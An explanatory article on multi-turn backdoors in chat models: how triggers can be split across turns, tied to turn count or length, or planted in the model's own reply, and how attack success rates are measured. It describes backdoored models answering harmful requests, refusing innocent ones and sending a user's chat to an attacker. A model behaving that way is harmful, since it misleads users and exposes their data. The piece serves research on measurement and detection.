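# Multi-turn backdoors in chat models: attack success rates and behaviour on clean inputs

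## What is a multi-turn backdoor?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. Otherwise the model behaves normally. In the simplest backdoors, the trigger is a word or phrase in the user's message. A multi-turn backdoor has a trigger that depends on the conversation so far, for instance on two topics that came up at different points, so the latest message can be ordinary. Since 2024, several research groups have built such backdoors into openly available chat models to find out how reliably they work and whether someone testing the model would notice them.

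### How a chat model reads a conversation

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Earlier turns are usually sent to the model again with each new message, because, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, each request for text is independent. In the guide's example, a knock-knock joke, the request sent when the user types "Orange" also contains the opening "knock knock" and the model's reply, "Who's there?". Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same cycle for the Claude models, where each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Software then turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the model only continues that sequence.

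*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Yang, Hao and Lin, 2025) writes the model's input at the third turn as (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃), where x is a user message and y is a reply. Any of these five pieces can affect the next reply, which is how a model can answer "and what about the second one?" A multi-turn backdoor needs no other mechanism, because a hidden rule can also make the reply at turn 3 depend on turn 1.

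A chat model can read only a limited amount of a conversation at once. For current Claude models, the limit is a million tokens. Past the limit, the service can summarise the earlier parts of the conversation, and some chat apps drop the oldest messages. A backdoor that depends on an early message would presumably stop working once that message was gone.

### A rule learned from examples

Developers usually make a chat model in two steps. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case conversations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone controls part of the training data. The altered examples pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns this link as it would any other pattern in its data.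 A reviewer cannot simply look up the resulting rule, because it is stored somewhere in the model's numerical weights rather than written in code.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, state the attacker's aim as a function with two branches. Let g be 1 when the trigger is present in the conversation and 0 when it is absent:

- if g = 1, the model gives the attacker's chosen reply;
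- if g = 0, the model replies approximately as the clean model would, meaning the same model without the backdoor.

A clean input is a conversation that does not contain the complete trigger. If the backdoor behaviour appears on a clean input, this is a false activation. False activations are a defect for the attacker because they expose the backdoor.

In this invented example, a shop's chat assistant has a hidden rule to recommend kettles from Tarnwick, a made-up brand, once the user has mentioned both houseplants and train travel. In every conversation below, the user's last message is the same question about which kettle to buy.

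| Earlier in the conversation | Kind of input | Reply to the kettle question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither topic | Clean | Compares several brands |
| Houseplants only | Clean, with a partial trigger | Compares several brands |
| Train travel only | Clean, with a partial trigger | Compares several brands |
| Houseplants and train travel | Complete trigger | Recommends Tarnwick |

A distributed trigger is split across different user messages and works only when all of its parts have appeared. An input with some of the parts but not all is a partial trigger. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the idea to secret sharing in cryptography, where a message is split into pieces and anyone with fewer than the required number learns nothing about it. The comparison is inexact because secret sharing has a mathematical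 guarantee, while a trained model only approximates its rule. Researchers therefore have to measure how often a partial trigger activates the backdoor.

### From image classifiers to chat models

In 2017, Gu and colleagues presented BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Later work covered text classifiers, and then large language models that follow instructions. According to Yang and colleagues, those studies were limited to single exchanges of one instruction and one response.

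Three groups extended backdoors to whole conversations at nearly the same time in 2024. The paper by Yang and colleagues, with Hao as first author, first appeared online in April. *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, by Chen, Ivanov and colleagues, followed at a security conference in July. The work of Tong and colleagues also dates from 2024. Each group describes its work as a first in some respect.

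Older backdoor attacks tied one isolated sentence to one malicious output. When Chen and colleagues tried these attacks on chatbots with a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation), the malicious output often appeared without any trigger. They spread the trigger across the dialogue partly to address this false activation.

### Three kinds of condition

All three 2024 studies use content spread over the user's messages, as in the kettle example. The content can be particular words or, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, whole topics, which a user can raise in any wording. An attacker also has more options in a conversation than in a single message, because the parts can appear in different turns and orders.

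A rule can also depend on how far the conversation has got, regardless of content. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the trigger is the turn number, and the model behaves normally until the chat reaches a chosen turn. The model isn't given this number, but it can learn to distinguish earlier turns from later ones using the speaker markers in the flattened sequence. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses length in tokens as the trigger. Language models have to encode each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and a rule can depend on that positional information. Any conversation that goes on long enough then sets off the backdoor.

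The newest variant puts the trigger in the model's own earlier reply. Yang and colleagues had set this possibility aside because they assumed an attacker cannot directly control what the model writes. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, showed that an attacker can do it indirectly, by asking an innocuous opening question that leads the model to use a particular word in its answer. Once that word is in the conversation, the model complies with a later harmful request that it would otherwise have refused. The paper calls the user's input "perfectly clean", which is fair as a description of the wording, but someone still has to ask an opening question that draws the word out, and the model does not always use it.

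These kinds can overlap. Lu et al. and Wen et al. also tested rules that required both specific content and a certain depth or length.

### Who could plant one, and who gets hurt

Planting a backdoor and triggering it are separate events, which may happen months apart and involve different people. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) calls the two phases injection and activation. Injection requires some control over how the model is made, and there are three obvious places to get it.

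Training data is the most open route for planting a backdoor. Chen and colleagues imagine an attacker who posts doctored text on sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit and waits for a developer to collect it. Tong and colleagues add crowdsourced contributions, outside data vendors and companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. It is not settled how much doctored text an attacker needs. A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For the largest of those models, that was 0.00016% of the training text. However, the study used a very simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made the model produce gibberish. It did not establish whether so few documents could produce more complicated behaviour, and it did not test triggers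 that span several turns.

An attacker can also insert the backdoor through the training code. Lu and colleagues assume an insider, a contractor or a compromised software supplier who tampers with the program that runs the fine-tuning. The stored data doesn't change, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

Finally, someone can hand over a finished model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers a person who has downloaded a model from a public repository and has no original to compare it with, so they can only check it by chatting with it. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a team receives a fine-tuned version of a base model it already has, so it can look at what changed in the weights. Neither recipient knows the trigger.

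NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to carry out in the real world because they require control over part of the training process. Its documented cases include Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016, and mass attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter. NIST does not describe any of its documented cases as a backdoor.

*ConfGuard* (2025) divides backdoor attacks by who triggers them, which largely determines who is harmed. When the attacker supplies the trigger, the main victim is the company running the model, whose product then generates output it should not. When ordinary users supply the trigger by accident, as the kettle buyer did, they are misled.

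Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish the data provider, the model's owner and the end user. In their second scenario, the owner and the user are both victims. Once the conversation passes a certain length, the model starts issuing commands that make connected software send private content to the attacker, even though nobody has typed anything suspicious. The paper presents this as a proof of concept. The danger is greatest where a model's output can trigger actions without human confirmation. A rule tied to the turn number likewise needs no attacker present, because any user who keeps talking will reach that turn.

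### How a backdoor differs from a jailbreak

A multi-turn jailbreak can look much like a multi-turn backdoor from the outside. NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. In Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless-looking messages and adapts to each reply until the model gives an answer it should have refused.

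A backdoor exists only in a model that someone has altered, while a jailbreak exploits a weakness that the developers unintentionally left in the original model, and in principle works on every copy. One way to tell them apart is to replay the same conversation on the clean model. If the clean model also complies, the conversation was a jailbreak. If it refuses, something in the other model's training caused the difference. However, people who download a model from a public repository often have no clean version for comparison.

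The terms "backdoor" and "jailbreak" overlap. NIST notes that a backdoor phrase can act as a universal jailbreak, unlocking harmful answers to any request, and the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built has much the same effect. But a backdoor can also make a model advertise a product, give worse answers or refuse to help, which a jailbreaker would not normally want.

### Helpful and harmless

A backdoored model is meant to look normal, so a tester needs to know what normal behaviour is. For a chat model, it means giving useful answers to ordinary requests (helpfulness) and handling harmful requests safely, usually by declining (harmlessness). The share of harmful requests a model answers safely is its refusal rate. Helpfulness and harmlessness need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that refused every request would have a perfect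 refusal rate but give no useful answers.

The published backdoors target either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the experiments of Tong and colleagues, the complete trigger makes the model refuse innocent requests. The models backdoored by Yang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues instead answer requests they should refuse. Tests with partial triggers need to check both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the design of Yang and colleagues, a model that has seen only the harmless one of its two trigger topics should remain helpful, and a model that has seen only a harmful one should continue to refuse.

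Zhang and colleagues also test ordinary requests in conversations where the trigger word has already appeared. Their rule is meant to change only the response to harmful requests, so the model should still answer ordinary ones normally.

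## How is attack success rate measured?

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test cases in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted:

ASR = successful triggered trials ÷ all triggered trials

If a tester runs 200 conversations that contain the complete trigger and the backdoor fires in 180 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. The main studies of multi-turn backdoors differ in what they count as a trial, what they count as a success, and who decides whether a trial succeeded, so an ASR of 95% can describe different events in different papers.

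Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a researcher's criterion for a successful attack from the judge that applies it. The judge may be a person, a text search or another language model, and is often a poor proxy for the criterion. They also warn against comparing rates that measure different things, giving the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Their paper is about jailbreaks and excludes attacks that need access to a model's weights or training, but both points apply equally to backdoors.

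| Study | One trial | Success | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A whole conversation | Any reply contains a fixed sentence | Text match |
| Tong and colleagues | A conversation with all trigger parts | The reply resembles a set refusal | Similarity score above 0.65 |
| Yang and colleagues | A conversation with both trigger topics | Safe answer on the first harmful topic, unsafe answer on the second | GPT-4 |
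| Lu and colleagues | One target turn | The reply is a fixed sentence | Exact match |
| Zhang and colleagues | A harmful request after the trigger word has appeared | Unsafe reply | Unspecified rules |

### Counting conversations or turns

Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 conversations and counted a success if the fixed sentence appeared in any of the model's replies. This gives the backdoor several chances per conversation. If a model produced the sentence in 40% of its replies, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in a five-reply conversation would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Real replies in one conversation are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. But if all conversations have the same number of replies, the per-conversation rate can never be lower than the average per-reply rate.

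The any-reply rule would also count a conversation as a success if the model produced the sentence after only the first part of the trigger, even though this is a false activation under the definition of a distributed trigger.

ASR also depends on where the tester puts the trigger. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues' models had a higher ASR with the trigger in every user message than with it in only the last several.

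Lu and colleagues measure attack success rate (ASR) per turn. In their main experiment, the backdoor should fire at every turn from the ninth onward, so a 15-turn conversation supplies seven trials, a nine-turn conversation supplies one, and shorter conversations supply none. Their test set has 100 conversations of each length from 2 to 15 turns, which works out to 2,800 target turns from the 700 conversations with at least nine turns. All four of their main ASRs match whole-number counts out of 2,800.

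Long conversations therefore count more in this average, and the seven trials from one conversation are not independent. If the model sees its own earlier replies, producing the fixed sentence at turn 9 could make it more likely to repeat the sentence at turn 10. This doesn't seem to explain much of the result, since a separate test of the paper's DeepSeek model at only the ninth turn gave an ASR between 96.9% and 98.6%, depending on the length of the preceding conversation.

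### Fixed sentences and similar ones

Exact matching is the easiest way to score attacks that we can trust. False positives are very rare, because a model without the backdoor would almost never produce the attacker's sentence word for word. But exact matching can miss successful attacks, since it counts a reply that changes one word as a failure. The measured attack success rate is therefore, if anything, slightly too low.

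Matching a fixed sentence only works for behaviour that always takes the same form. Lu and colleagues also trained models to give short, less informative answers from the ninth turn onward. Those answers differ between conversations, so they had no fixed sentence to match and reported no ASR. Instead, they had GPT-4 rate the replies on a ten-point scale, and the backdoored models scored between 1.9 and 3.3 points below the clean models at the target turns. This difference measures how much worse the average answer became, not the share of turns in which the backdoor fired.

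Tong and colleagues wanted the backdoor to produce a refusal, which a model can word in many ways, so they measured how similar each reply was to a set refusal sentence. They used a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to turn both texts into lists of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. Identical texts score 1, and the score falls as the texts become less similar. They counted the backdoor as having fired if a reply scored above 0.65, a threshold chosen to accept reworded refusals and exclude arbitrary answers.

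Raising the threshold can only lower the attack success rate or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the number of false activations, because Tong and colleagues apply the same threshold to conversations without the trigger. They report results only at a threshold of 0.65, and acknowledge that their evaluation could be more robust.

A similarity score also does not show whether the trigger caused a refusal, so the result on clean inputs is essential. In the worst case, a Llama-3 model with rare words as triggers and a poisoning rate of 5% (the share of training examples the attacker altered), the ASR was 74.98%, but the model also gave replies that counted as the set refusal in 35.53% of clean conversations. The trigger therefore raised the rate by about 39 percentage points, roughly half of what the ASR alone suggests. The similarity threshold probably does not explain the refusals on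 clean inputs, since a Mistral model in the same experiment gave none. More likely, the Llama-3 model had learned to refuse but had not learned exactly when to do so.

### Judging whether an answer is harmful

When a backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, measuring attack success requires judging whether each answer is harmful. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. In one of their settings, where both trigger topics are harmful, an attack counts as successful only if the model handles the question on the first topic safely and then gives an unsafe answer on the second.

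This test is strict because it counts an attack as successful only if the model's first answer is safe and its second is unsafe. A model that had lost its safety training and answered everything would score zero, because its first answer would never be safe. An ASR of 94% means that at least 94% of the first answers were safe and at least 94% of the second answers were unsafe. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include this kind of check in the ASR itself.

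The ASR also depends on the instructions given to GPT-4, which define a safe response as one that avoids a direct answer or warns about illegal or unethical risks. Read literally, this definition counts a reply as safe even if it gives full instructions, as long as it adds a warning. This lowers the ASR on the second question, because some harmful answers don't count. It raises the ASR on the first question, because an answer with a warning passes as safe.

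Another team could score the same replies differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, had people rate replies from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. Replies that largely comply but include disclaimers get a 4 on this scale, but GPT-4 would have marked them safe under the instructions above.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check replies to harmless requests, but scored replies to harmful requests with what they call a rule-based method, without describing the rules. A common approach is to search for standard refusal phrases and treat any reply without one as unsafe. If they did this, a rambling or empty answer would count as a success for the attacker.

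### Errors by automated judges

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and they push the ASR in opposite directions. If t is the true success rate, d the share of real successes the judge detects, and f the share of real failures it wrongly marks as successes, then:

reported ASR = t × d + (1 − t) × f

A high rate of agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't show whether a published ASR is too high or too low. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, the judge agreed with human annotators on 90.8% of 500 replies. It marked 43 safe replies as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones, so it reported 45% unsafe replies where people found 37%. The paper calls its ASRs upper bounds. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge agreed with human labels on 86.7% of 270 replies, but it missed 26 violations and, by subtraction, raised only 10 false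 alarms. This made its rate about 6 points too low, and the paper calls its ASRs lower bounds.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the most pessimistic evidence. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreak attacks that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 labels were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so the judge was right about 22% of the time. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that labels become less common towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.) The paper then tested four other judges and concluded that, on average, they performed only slightly better than a coin flip.

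That result doesn't necessarily apply to backdoors. All the labelled replies had already passed one judge, which removed the easy refusals and left unusually hard cases. One of the attacks also tried each request up to 10,000 times, giving a judge many chances to wrongly count a reply as a success. Most backdoor tests use a single reply per trial. Chen and colleagues check several, but they search for a fixed sentence, which leaves little room for misjudgement.

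*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests correcting an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. Precision depends heavily on how often the attack really works, however. Take a judge with the error rates from *SARSteer*, where d is 98.4% and f is 13.7%:

| True success rate | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 5% | 18% | 27% |
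| 95% | 94% | 99% |

The same judge has very low precision when an attack rarely works and very high precision when it nearly always does. Correcting a backdoor's ASR with a precision figure measured on mostly unsuccessful jailbreaks would therefore lower it far too much. False alarms distort low rates, such as those of clean models, much more than high ones.

The correction also accounts only for false positives. People labelled just the replies that the first judge had flagged, so the audit does not show how many harmful replies that judge missed.

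### What does a clean model score on the same test?

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a model produces the attacker's target behaviour when the trigger is present. To find out how much of that behaviour the backdoor caused, a tester also has to run the same triggered conversations on a clean model.

Yang and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean models trained from the same starting point on the same ordinary conversations, but without the poisoned ones. In the setting with two harmful topics, the attack success rate was 94% for the backdoored Vicuna-7B and 12% for the clean one, so the backdoor added 82 percentage points.

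The clean model had no hidden rule, so something else must explain its 12%. Safety training is imperfect, so a clean model sometimes answers harmful questions. In two other tests, the clean Vicuna-7B gave unsafe answers to 4% and 6% of harmful requests. GPT-4's judging errors could account for some of the rest. As calculated above, such errors can produce a 14% rate for a model that never gives an unsafe answer, although the error rates used there came from a different study and a simpler test. Yang and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

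Subtracting the baseline solves part of this problem. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, false alarms cannot create a difference between them. The reported difference would still be too small, because by the formula above it would be the true difference multiplied by d − f. But the error rates may differ between the models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy varies with the model that wrote the replies, and training a backdoor into a model could change its style enough to affect the judge's accuracy.

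The baseline matters more for weaker models. Across the three models and two settings that Yang and colleagues tested, clean models scored between 3% and 18%. TinyLlama, the smallest of the three, had the highest baseline. Its clean version scored 18% and its backdoored version 76%, so the backdoor added 58 points.

The other studies do not give a clean model's ASR in their main results. This hardly matters for Chen and colleagues or for the fixed replies of Lu and colleagues, because the expected baseline is close to zero. It matters more for Zhang and colleagues, whose clean models could have answered some harmful requests anyway. The nearest substitute is to compare the backdoored model's replies with and without the trigger word. At a 5% poisoning rate, their LLaMA2 model gave an unsafe reply in 93.75% of conversations where the word had appeared and in about 11% of those where the opening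 question had failed to elicit it. The gap of about 83 points is good evidence that the word affects the replies, but it does not show how the original model would have replied.

### How precise is 94 out of 100?

The 94% for Vicuna-7B comes from 100 test conversations. Another 100 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of trials and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is:

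(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.94 and n = 100, this gives an interval of about 88% to 97%. The interval extends further down than up because a rate cannot exceed 100%. With 1,000 conversations, the same 94% would give an interval of about 92% to 95%.

The clean model's score of 12 out of 100 has a confidence interval of about 7% to 20%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, the two models differ by roughly 72 to 88 points, so chance cannot explain the backdoor's effect. Chance could easily explain smaller differences, so the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B's score of 89% in the same setting is not enough to conclude that its backdoor is less reliable than Vicuna's.

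These intervals cover only the variation that comes from randomly choosing test conversations. They don't cover bias in the judge, a different pair of trigger topics or differences between training runs. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement, and running more trials reduces only the sampling variation.

### Success given the trigger, and success overall

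In most of these experiments, the tester puts the trigger into the conversation or continues until the target turn, so the trigger is present in every trial. The backdoor built by Zhang and colleagues instead requires the model itself to produce the trigger word in its answer to the opening question, and sometimes it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues handle this by reporting two numbers. The trigger induction rate is the share of opening questions that produce the word. The ASR is then the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply, counting only the conversations in which the word appeared. It is a conditional rate, and the overall rate is the product of the two:

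overall success = trigger rate × success given the trigger

| Model, 5% poisoning | Trigger rate | ASR given the trigger | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 60% | 93.75% | about 56% |
| Gemma | 22% | 100% | about 22% |

Gemma's backdoor has a perfect conditional success rate, but nearly four out of five attempts in this test would have failed because the word never came up. Gemma also has a higher conditional rate than LLaMA2 but a much lower overall rate.

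The products are approximate because the trigger rate appears to combine two sets of 100 conversations, one followed by harmful requests and one by ordinary requests, while the ASR uses only the harmful set. The published percentages suggest that, in the harmful set, 64 LLaMA2 conversations contained the trigger word and 60 of those ended in an unsafe reply. For Gemma, they suggest that 25 contained the word and all 25 ended in an unsafe reply. These counts would give overall rates of 60% and 25%, slightly higher than the products.

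The reconstruction also shows that a score of 100% can come from little data. A result of 25 out of 25 has a 95% interval of about 87% to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection. They say they deliberately used varied opening questions, some of which would fail to produce the trigger word, because they also wanted to measure how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. They argue that a real attacker would choose questions that reliably produce the word, so they treat the conditional ASR as a close approximation of the overall rate.

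Their Appendix E tests part of this argument. They picked five opening questions by hand and asked each one 40 times, giving 200 trials for every combination of model and poisoning rate. The word appeared every time, in all four models and at all three poisoning rates. The low trigger rates in the main test are therefore not a fixed limit of the attack, since someone who can choose the opening question can get these models to produce the word very reliably.

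The appendix doesn't establish the overall success rate, because it reports only the first turn and gives no results for a harmful request after one of the five questions. The claim that overall success is near 94% for LLaMA2 or 100% for Gemma combines a trigger rate from one set of questions with an ASR from another. The estimate is plausible, since the backdoor is supposed to respond to the word wherever it appears, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it directly. The 200 trials also cover only five selected questions, so they show that those questions work consistently but provide little evidence of how easily an attacker would find others.

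The conditional ASR is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who has already found a reliable opening question. A tester who tries many different openings without knowing the trigger word should expect far fewer activations. Even the 56% and 22% rates would be too high an estimate, because they come from questions written to elicit the word.

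## How often do published multi-turn backdoors fire?

Most published multi-turn backdoors fire in more than 80% of trials when the complete trigger is present. The attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 63% to 100% in the main results of the studies below. The triggered behaviours vary widely, from repeating one fixed sentence to answering harmful questions, and the highest rates usually come from the most favourable of several settings.

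| Study | Models | Trigger | Target behaviour | Triggered trials behind each ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DialoGPT-medium (347 million parameters); also GPT-Neo, OPT and LLaMA models of 125 to 350 million | A short word or punctuation mark repeated in the user's messages | A fixed sentence containing a link | 1,000 conversations | 97.6–100% on DialoGPT |
| Tong and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Two parts, in the user's first two messages | Needless refusal | About 1,155 conversations | Mistral 79–99.65%; Llama-3 63–99.7% |
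| Yang and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B, Vicuna-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Two topics, in different user messages | Unsafe answer | 100 conversations | TinyLlama 76% and 86%; Vicuna 94% and 93%; Llama-3.1 89% and 90% |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models | The ninth turn or any later one | A fixed sentence | 2,800 turns | 96.0–99.4%, average 98.10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, DeepSeek-R1 | A word in the model's own earlier reply | Unsafe answer | About 25 to 69 conversations | 84–100% once the word has appeared |
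| Wen and colleagues, single inputs | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini, Olmo-3-7B | Length of the input | One fixed label for a news article | About 32 to 196 inputs | Above 96% |
| Wen and colleagues, growing chats | One model | Length of the conversation | A command to email the chat to the attacker | 32 conversations | 78.1% above 700 tokens |

The test sizes marked "about" are inferred from the published percentages. For example, all eighteen of Tong and colleagues' main rates match whole-number counts out of 1,155.

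### Headline figures and typical ones

Tong and colleagues split the trigger across the user's first two messages, after which the backdoored model should refuse a harmless request. They tested three kinds of trigger (rare words, people's names and strings found by an automated search) at three poisoning rates on two models. In the abstract they report an attack success rate of over 99% with 5% of the training data altered. At that poisoning rate, only Mistral-7B with rare words exceeded 99%, reaching 99.05%. The other two Mistral models reached 94% and 98%, and the three Llama-3-8B models reached between 63% and 75%.

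Four of the eighteen results are above 99%. The average is 94% for Mistral and 80% for Llama-3, so "over 99%" is a best case.

More poisoning did not reliably make the backdoor fire more often. On Llama-3, the attack success rate mostly rose with the poisoning rate. On Mistral, the name trigger's success rate fell from 97.58% at the lowest poisoning rate to 85.11% at the highest, while the rate for the searched strings rose from 93.94% to 99.65%, then fell to 79.48%. There were more than a thousand test conversations, so swings this large can't be explained by chance in which conversations were chosen.

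Tong and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning confuses the model, or that more training examples with partial triggers make it less responsive to complete ones. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the result. They give one figure per combination, so their results don't show how much two models trained the same way would differ. Wen and colleagues are unusual in reporting the spread. With 90 poisoned examples, their length-triggered backdoors had an average ASR of 91.43%, plus or minus 8.49 points.

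The ASR also depends on the trigger word. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment with one trigger word and then repeated it with two others. The ASR was between 84% and 100% with the main word, across every combination of model and poisoning rate, but went as low as 73% with the other two. Gemma's backdoor fired every time with the main word at all three poisoning rates, but only 73% of the time with one alternative word at the lowest rate and 77% with the other at the middle rate.

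Zhang and colleagues write that their attack's success rate approaches 100% at a 5% poisoning rate. Across the three words and four models, seven of the twelve results at that poisoning rate are exactly 100%, and the other five range from 73% to 95%. Some of these results come from few conversations. The 73% is probably 38 out of 52, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 83%. DeepSeek-R1's 84%, the lowest result with the main word, is probably 31 out of 37, with an interval of about 69% to 92%.

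The weight to give the best reported success rates depends on the attacker. Someone who trains the model can try several versions and release the one that works best, so the highest rates are a fair guide to what that person could achieve. An attacker who plants doctored text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it gets one attempt and never sees the intermediate results, so the average and low rates are more informative in that case.

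### Does splitting the trigger make it less reliable?

Multi-turn backdoors fired as reliably, or nearly as reliably, as backdoors with a single condition in the experiments that compared them, even though a rule with several conditions sounds harder to learn.

Chen and colleagues trained DialoGPT-medium, a small chatbot model released before ChatGPT, on everyday English dialogues. The trigger appeared in one user message in the single-turn version of their attack and in every user message in the multi-turn version. They tested each of twelve triggers, six interjections people type in chats and six punctuation marks, on 1,000 conversations.

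With interjections, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.4% for the single-turn version and 99.5% for the multi-turn version. With punctuation marks, the averages were 83.0% and 99.0%. Single-turn results for punctuation ranged from 57.5% to 96.6%, while all six multi-turn results were above 97%. The mark with the lowest ASR when it appeared in a single message had the highest ASR when it appeared in every message. At a poisoning rate of 1%, half that of the main experiment, the multi-turn version had nearly twice the average ASR of the single-turn version.

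Part of this advantage may come from the test design, because any reply can count as a success. A trigger in every message gives the backdoor several chances to fire, while the single-turn version gets roughly one. The comparison shows that repeating a trigger makes the attack more reliable, but not that the model learned a rule combining several messages. A model that responded to each trigger separately, and only some of the time, could produce a similar result.

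Yang and colleagues test a combined rule more clearly, because its two parts differ. In one setting, both topics are harmful, and the model should refuse the user's question about the first, then give an unsafe answer about the second. In the other setting, the first topic is harmless, and the model should answer that question helpfully before giving the unsafe answer.

Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 76% for their backdoor with two harmful topics on TinyLlama, and 78% for a backdoor that used an existing method and needed only one. With 100 test conversations, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison if anything understates how well the two-topic backdoor works, because its attacks counted as successful only if the model's first answer was safe.

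That extra check probably explains part of why TinyLlama's ASR was lower with two harmful topics (76%) than when the first topic was harmless (86%). Models almost always answer a harmless question safely, but a small model with imperfect safety training sometimes fails to refuse a harmful one, and each such failure counts against the backdoor when both topics are harmful. Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same ASR in both settings.

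With two harmful topics, the backdoor raised the ASR over the clean model's score by 82 percentage points on Vicuna and 85 on Llama-3.1, although the backdoored Vicuna had the higher ASR. With one harmless topic, the gains were 90 points on Vicuna and 83 on Llama-3.1. On this evidence, neither model is consistently easier to backdoor.

Lu and colleagues' main backdoor depends only on the turn number, but they also built a version that requires a particular word. Across their four models, the average attack success rate was 98.10% with the turn number alone and 97.17% with both conditions, and no model was below 95%.

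These results are consistent across different kinds of trigger and different behaviours, but nobody has tested how far the pattern extends. Yang and colleagues describe the attack for any number of topics but tested only two. They expect training to be harder with more topics, because the model's behaviour must stay unchanged for more partial combinations.

### What happens when the parts move?

In a real conversation, the parts of a distributed trigger will rarely appear exactly where they did in training. Tong and colleagues tested Mistral with the trigger's two parts swapped and, separately, with only the second part moved, from the user's second message to the third.

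| Kind of trigger | Usual places | Order swapped | One turn in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% |
| Names | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% |
| Searched strings | 79–99.65% | 79–99.6% | 12–76% |

Swapping the order changed the ASR by no more than about a point for names and searched strings, but lowered it by 11 to 29 points for rare words. Averaged over the nine models, the ASR was 94% with the parts in their usual places, 88% with the order swapped and 54% with an extra turn between them. In the most extreme case, a backdoor fired in 99.65% of ordinary trials, 99.57% after the swap and only 11.77% with the extra turn.

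The ASR fell by 40 points on average, so Tong and colleagues probably understate the loss when they write that it degrades "somewhat". Their explanation, that the model begins to forget the earlier context, is also doubtful, because a model like Mistral can easily use the context of a three-turn conversation.

More likely, the model learned the positions of the trigger's parts as well as their content. In training, the complete trigger always occupied the first two user messages. Swapping the parts keeps both in those messages, but the extra turn moves the second part to a message where it had never completed the trigger in training. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the extra turn changed both the distance between the parts and the position of the second part. The abstract's claim that the backdoor is "invariant to the position of the trigger utterance" holds for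 swaps with two of the three kinds of trigger, but not for the extra turn.

For a tester, this means that even the right trigger can fail to expose a backdoor if its parts are in the wrong places. Suppose the tester somehow has both parts but leaves a turn between them. If each new conversation is an independent trial, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ASR)

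For a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor fire at least once, a tester would need four conversations containing the trigger at the average ASR of 54%, or 24 at 11.77%. With the trigger's parts in their usual places, one conversation would nearly always be enough. Reusing the same few prompts would be less informative than these figures suggest, because the trials would not be independent.

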